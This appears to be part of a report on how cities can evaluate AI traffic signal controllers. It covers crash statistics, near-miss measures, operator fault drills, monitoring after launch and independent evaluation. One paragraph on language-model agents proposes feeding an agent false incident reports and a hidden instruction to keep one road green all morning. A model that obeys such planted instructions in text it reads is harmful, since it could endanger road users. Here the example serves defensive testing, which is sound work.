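Suppose 62 junctions run for six months without a serious crash. That is 31 junction-years of experience. If the true rate were r serious crashes per junction-year, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−31r), which falls to 5% when 31r is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / 31 ≈ 0.1 serious crashes per junction-year,

or about six a year across the 62 junctions. If the old signals had half that rate, the new system could have almost doubled the danger without the trial revealing it.

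A longer trial helps little. If the rate under the old controller is 0.05 per junction-year, detecting a 20% rise with 80% power would take about 8,600 junction-years under each controller, or nearly 140 years with 62 junctions.

Researchers therefore combine many junctions and several years of records. *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* (Ma et al., 2015) covers 47 junctions in Virginia, with 235 junction-years of data before adaptive control and 66 after it. Total crashes fell by 17%. Crashes that killed or injured someone fell by an estimated 8%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with no change or a small rise.

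Other studies had different results. FHWA's 2021 crash study found no reliable change in Florida. In Texas, rear-end crashes fell by 44% but nothing else clearly changed, while in Virginia fatal and severe crashes fell by 36%. In *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control*, Tang, Gayah and Donnell estimated slightly more crashes in total and fewer with deaths or injuries, but neither result was statistically significant. These studies give little reason to expect a large rise in crashes from adaptive control in general. They don't show that a new AI controller is safe, because it may choose very different timings.

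### Near misses as an early warning

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a trial can collect enough of them in weeks or months. One measure of a near miss is time-to-collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious conflict. Another measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. It is one second if a car crosses a pedestrian's path a second after the pedestrian has left it.

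Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure works for every kind of conflict. The simple form of time-to-collision suits cars following each other, while post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and pedestrians. Salah and colleagues also warn that tracking software can lose track of a road user just when two road users are working out who goes first. Evaluators should have people watch a sample of the video to check how many near misses the software missed or wrongly reported.

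How well near misses predict crashes is less certain. Researchers usually check by comparing the two across many sites, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) reports that the ratio between them isn't stable. A newer method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends it to the point where a collision would occur.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) predicts crash rates from simulated traffic conflicts at five junctions in Leeds, England. SUMO's standard driving model gave predictions that were zero or invalid. With a model that had learned from real driving, one version of the method put all five predictions within the statistical range of the recorded crash rates, and another version put three within it.

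This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each junction had only three years of crash records, so the ranges were wide. At one junction averaging one crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct, and someone who guessed 1.5 crashes a year everywhere would also have scored five out of five. The simulated crashes were no use as a measure, since at one junction they implied 47,304 crashes a year when the real figure was fewer than three. A supplier's claim that its controller caused no crashes in SUMO is equally uninformative, because the standard driving models are built to avoid collisions.

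Even an obvious warning sign may not predict crashes. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) examined data from 42 junctions in three US states and found no meaningful link between crashes and how often cars entered on red. Only 27 approaches, all in Utah, had detectors suitable for that comparison, so a link may still exist.

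Evaluators should count each type of near miss, or conflict, separately. In a simulation of SCATS on two Utah roads, total and rear-end conflicts fell but crossing and lane-changing conflicts rose, according to FHWA's crash study. A crossing conflict can lead to a side-on crash, which is often worse than a rear-end one. The study also describes a comparison at two junctions in Surrey, Canada, where conflicts became 16% to 69% more frequent after adaptive control began.

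A city can reasonably stop a trial if serious near misses between cars and pedestrians clearly rise. A fall is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that the streets are safer, so the city should still follow the crash records for years.

### Testing the operators

An evaluation needs to test the software and its operators together, because people who rely on a usually accurate system may not notice when it fails. Evaluators can run this test in a replica control room with simulated traffic, so that they can create queues without delaying real drivers.

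They would plant faults at times the operators don't know, some with an alarm and some without:

- a camera image that froze ten minutes ago
- a green that gets slightly longer every cycle
- a plan that sends cars into a closed street
- a stop command that fails at one make of controller

For each fault, evaluators would record whether anyone noticed it, how long that took, what the operator did and when traffic recovered. The slowest detections matter more than the average, because a fault that nobody notices for half an hour can take more than an hour to clear.

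The test also needs unusual decisions that are correct, such as a long green for a side road after a concert. Otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by overriding everything. Suppose two teams each face 20 faults and 20 unusual but correct decisions. The first team catches 18 faults but overrides 10 correct decisions. The second catches 16 faults and overrides one correct decision. If most unusual decisions in normal work are correct, the second team will probably keep traffic moving better.

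Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a team catches 18, its measured rate is 90%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Adding more faults to each shift would narrow that range but make the test unrealistic, because operators who see a fault every ten minutes stay more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift. It is better to run more shifts, including several with no faults.

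Evaluators should also rerun the same incidents without the operators. If traffic recovers just as quickly when nobody intervenes, the city can't count human supervision as a safeguard for those incidents, however well the staff know the system.

### Extra tests for language-model agents

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent in their main comparison five times and note that models can vary even at the setting meant to make them most consistent. Five runs may be enough to compare averages, but they can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent writes a dangerous plan in 2% of runs, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing one in five runs. Evaluators would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance.

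An evaluation should also compare the agent with a simpler system. On a programming test, Kapoor and colleagues found that calling a model again after a failure, with slightly more randomness each time, was about as accurate as the best complex agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. In traffic control, a fair comparison would be a conventional controller with a short list of rules for closed lanes. The results should include the cost per incident and the response time.

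Evaluators should test separately how the agent handles incident reports, because an agent that reads text can act on false text. They could send it a report that names the wrong lane, presents yesterday's crash as new or contradicts the camera footage. They should also hide an instruction in a report, such as a message supposedly from a driver that tells the agent to keep one road green all morning. The agent fails if it makes a large change based on a single unconfirmed report, or if it follows the hidden instruction at all.

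A pass applies only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the language model, evaluators should repeat the tests and add some cases that the supplier hasn't seen. They also need to save a copy of the agent's memory. TrafficClaw and Virtual Traffic Police both add to their own notes as they run, so their decisions could change without a software update. With agents like these, a city could freeze the memory between tests or repeat a short set of tests every month.

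### After launch

A nine-month trial can't cover every winter, roadworks scheme or failing detector that the system will encounter. FHWA's guidance recommends repeated checks over months and years instead of one study soon after installation. Signal plans can also get worse through unintended changes. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans* (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) examines real plan changes across 10 cities with more than 9,900 junctions and warns that some can harm traffic.

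The city could keep checking by continuing the switchback at a low rate, running the conventional plan on one randomly chosen weekday a month. With 12 such days and about 250 under the AI system each year, and the same daily variation of 12%, it could detect a difference of about 10%. The days on the conventional plan would also test the stored fallback plans. If the AI system no longer outperformed those plans, the city would find out before renewing the contract.

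The city should also set rules for stopping the system before it launches, when nobody yet has to defend a disappointing result. For example, it could return to the conventional plan automatically if a junction breaks a pedestrian limit twice in a day, and suspend the system if ambulance journeys clearly get slower.

### Who should run the evaluation, and what should they publish?

The supplier shouldn't evaluate its own system, because a good result helps it sell more of them. The officials who chose the system also have a reason to want it to succeed. An independent evaluator, such as a university team or another public agency, should do the work for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The supplier can check the report for factual errors but shouldn't be able to change or block it.

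The measurements need to be independent too. An evaluation agent like Chaoyang's may rely on the same faulty camera image as the software it assesses. Evaluators can use their own cameras, bus travel times, ambulance records and people with stopwatches at crossings. They also have to check what each source leaves out. In Mesa, Bluetooth readers recorded some trips as about a minute shorter than test drives did, probably because the readers missed the queue at the last junction.

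Before the trial, the evaluator should publish the main measures, the failure limits, the conventional plans used for comparison and the rules for excluding a day. This makes it harder to drop an awkward result later. FHWA's guidance warns against discarding slow trips behind buses to show only the best ones, and says not to automatically exclude trips during heavy congestion and roadworks.

Afterwards, the city should publish the results for every measure, including disappointing ones, with daily figures for each junction, the software version, and a list of faults and overrides. Percentages should appear beside the original numbers. A rise in waiting time from 4 seconds to 6 is a 50% increase that hardly anyone would notice, while a rise from 80 seconds to 96 is only 20% but may lead pedestrians to cross on red. The city can withhold details that would help an attacker, such as how operators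 log in, and should remove anything that identifies individual travellers.

The full evaluation would cost more than many towns can afford, and a system that only suggests new timings to an engineer doesn't need every stage. Towns that buy the same product could share the laboratory tests and run one switchback trial together. Each town would still have to test its own stored plans, override commands and staff.
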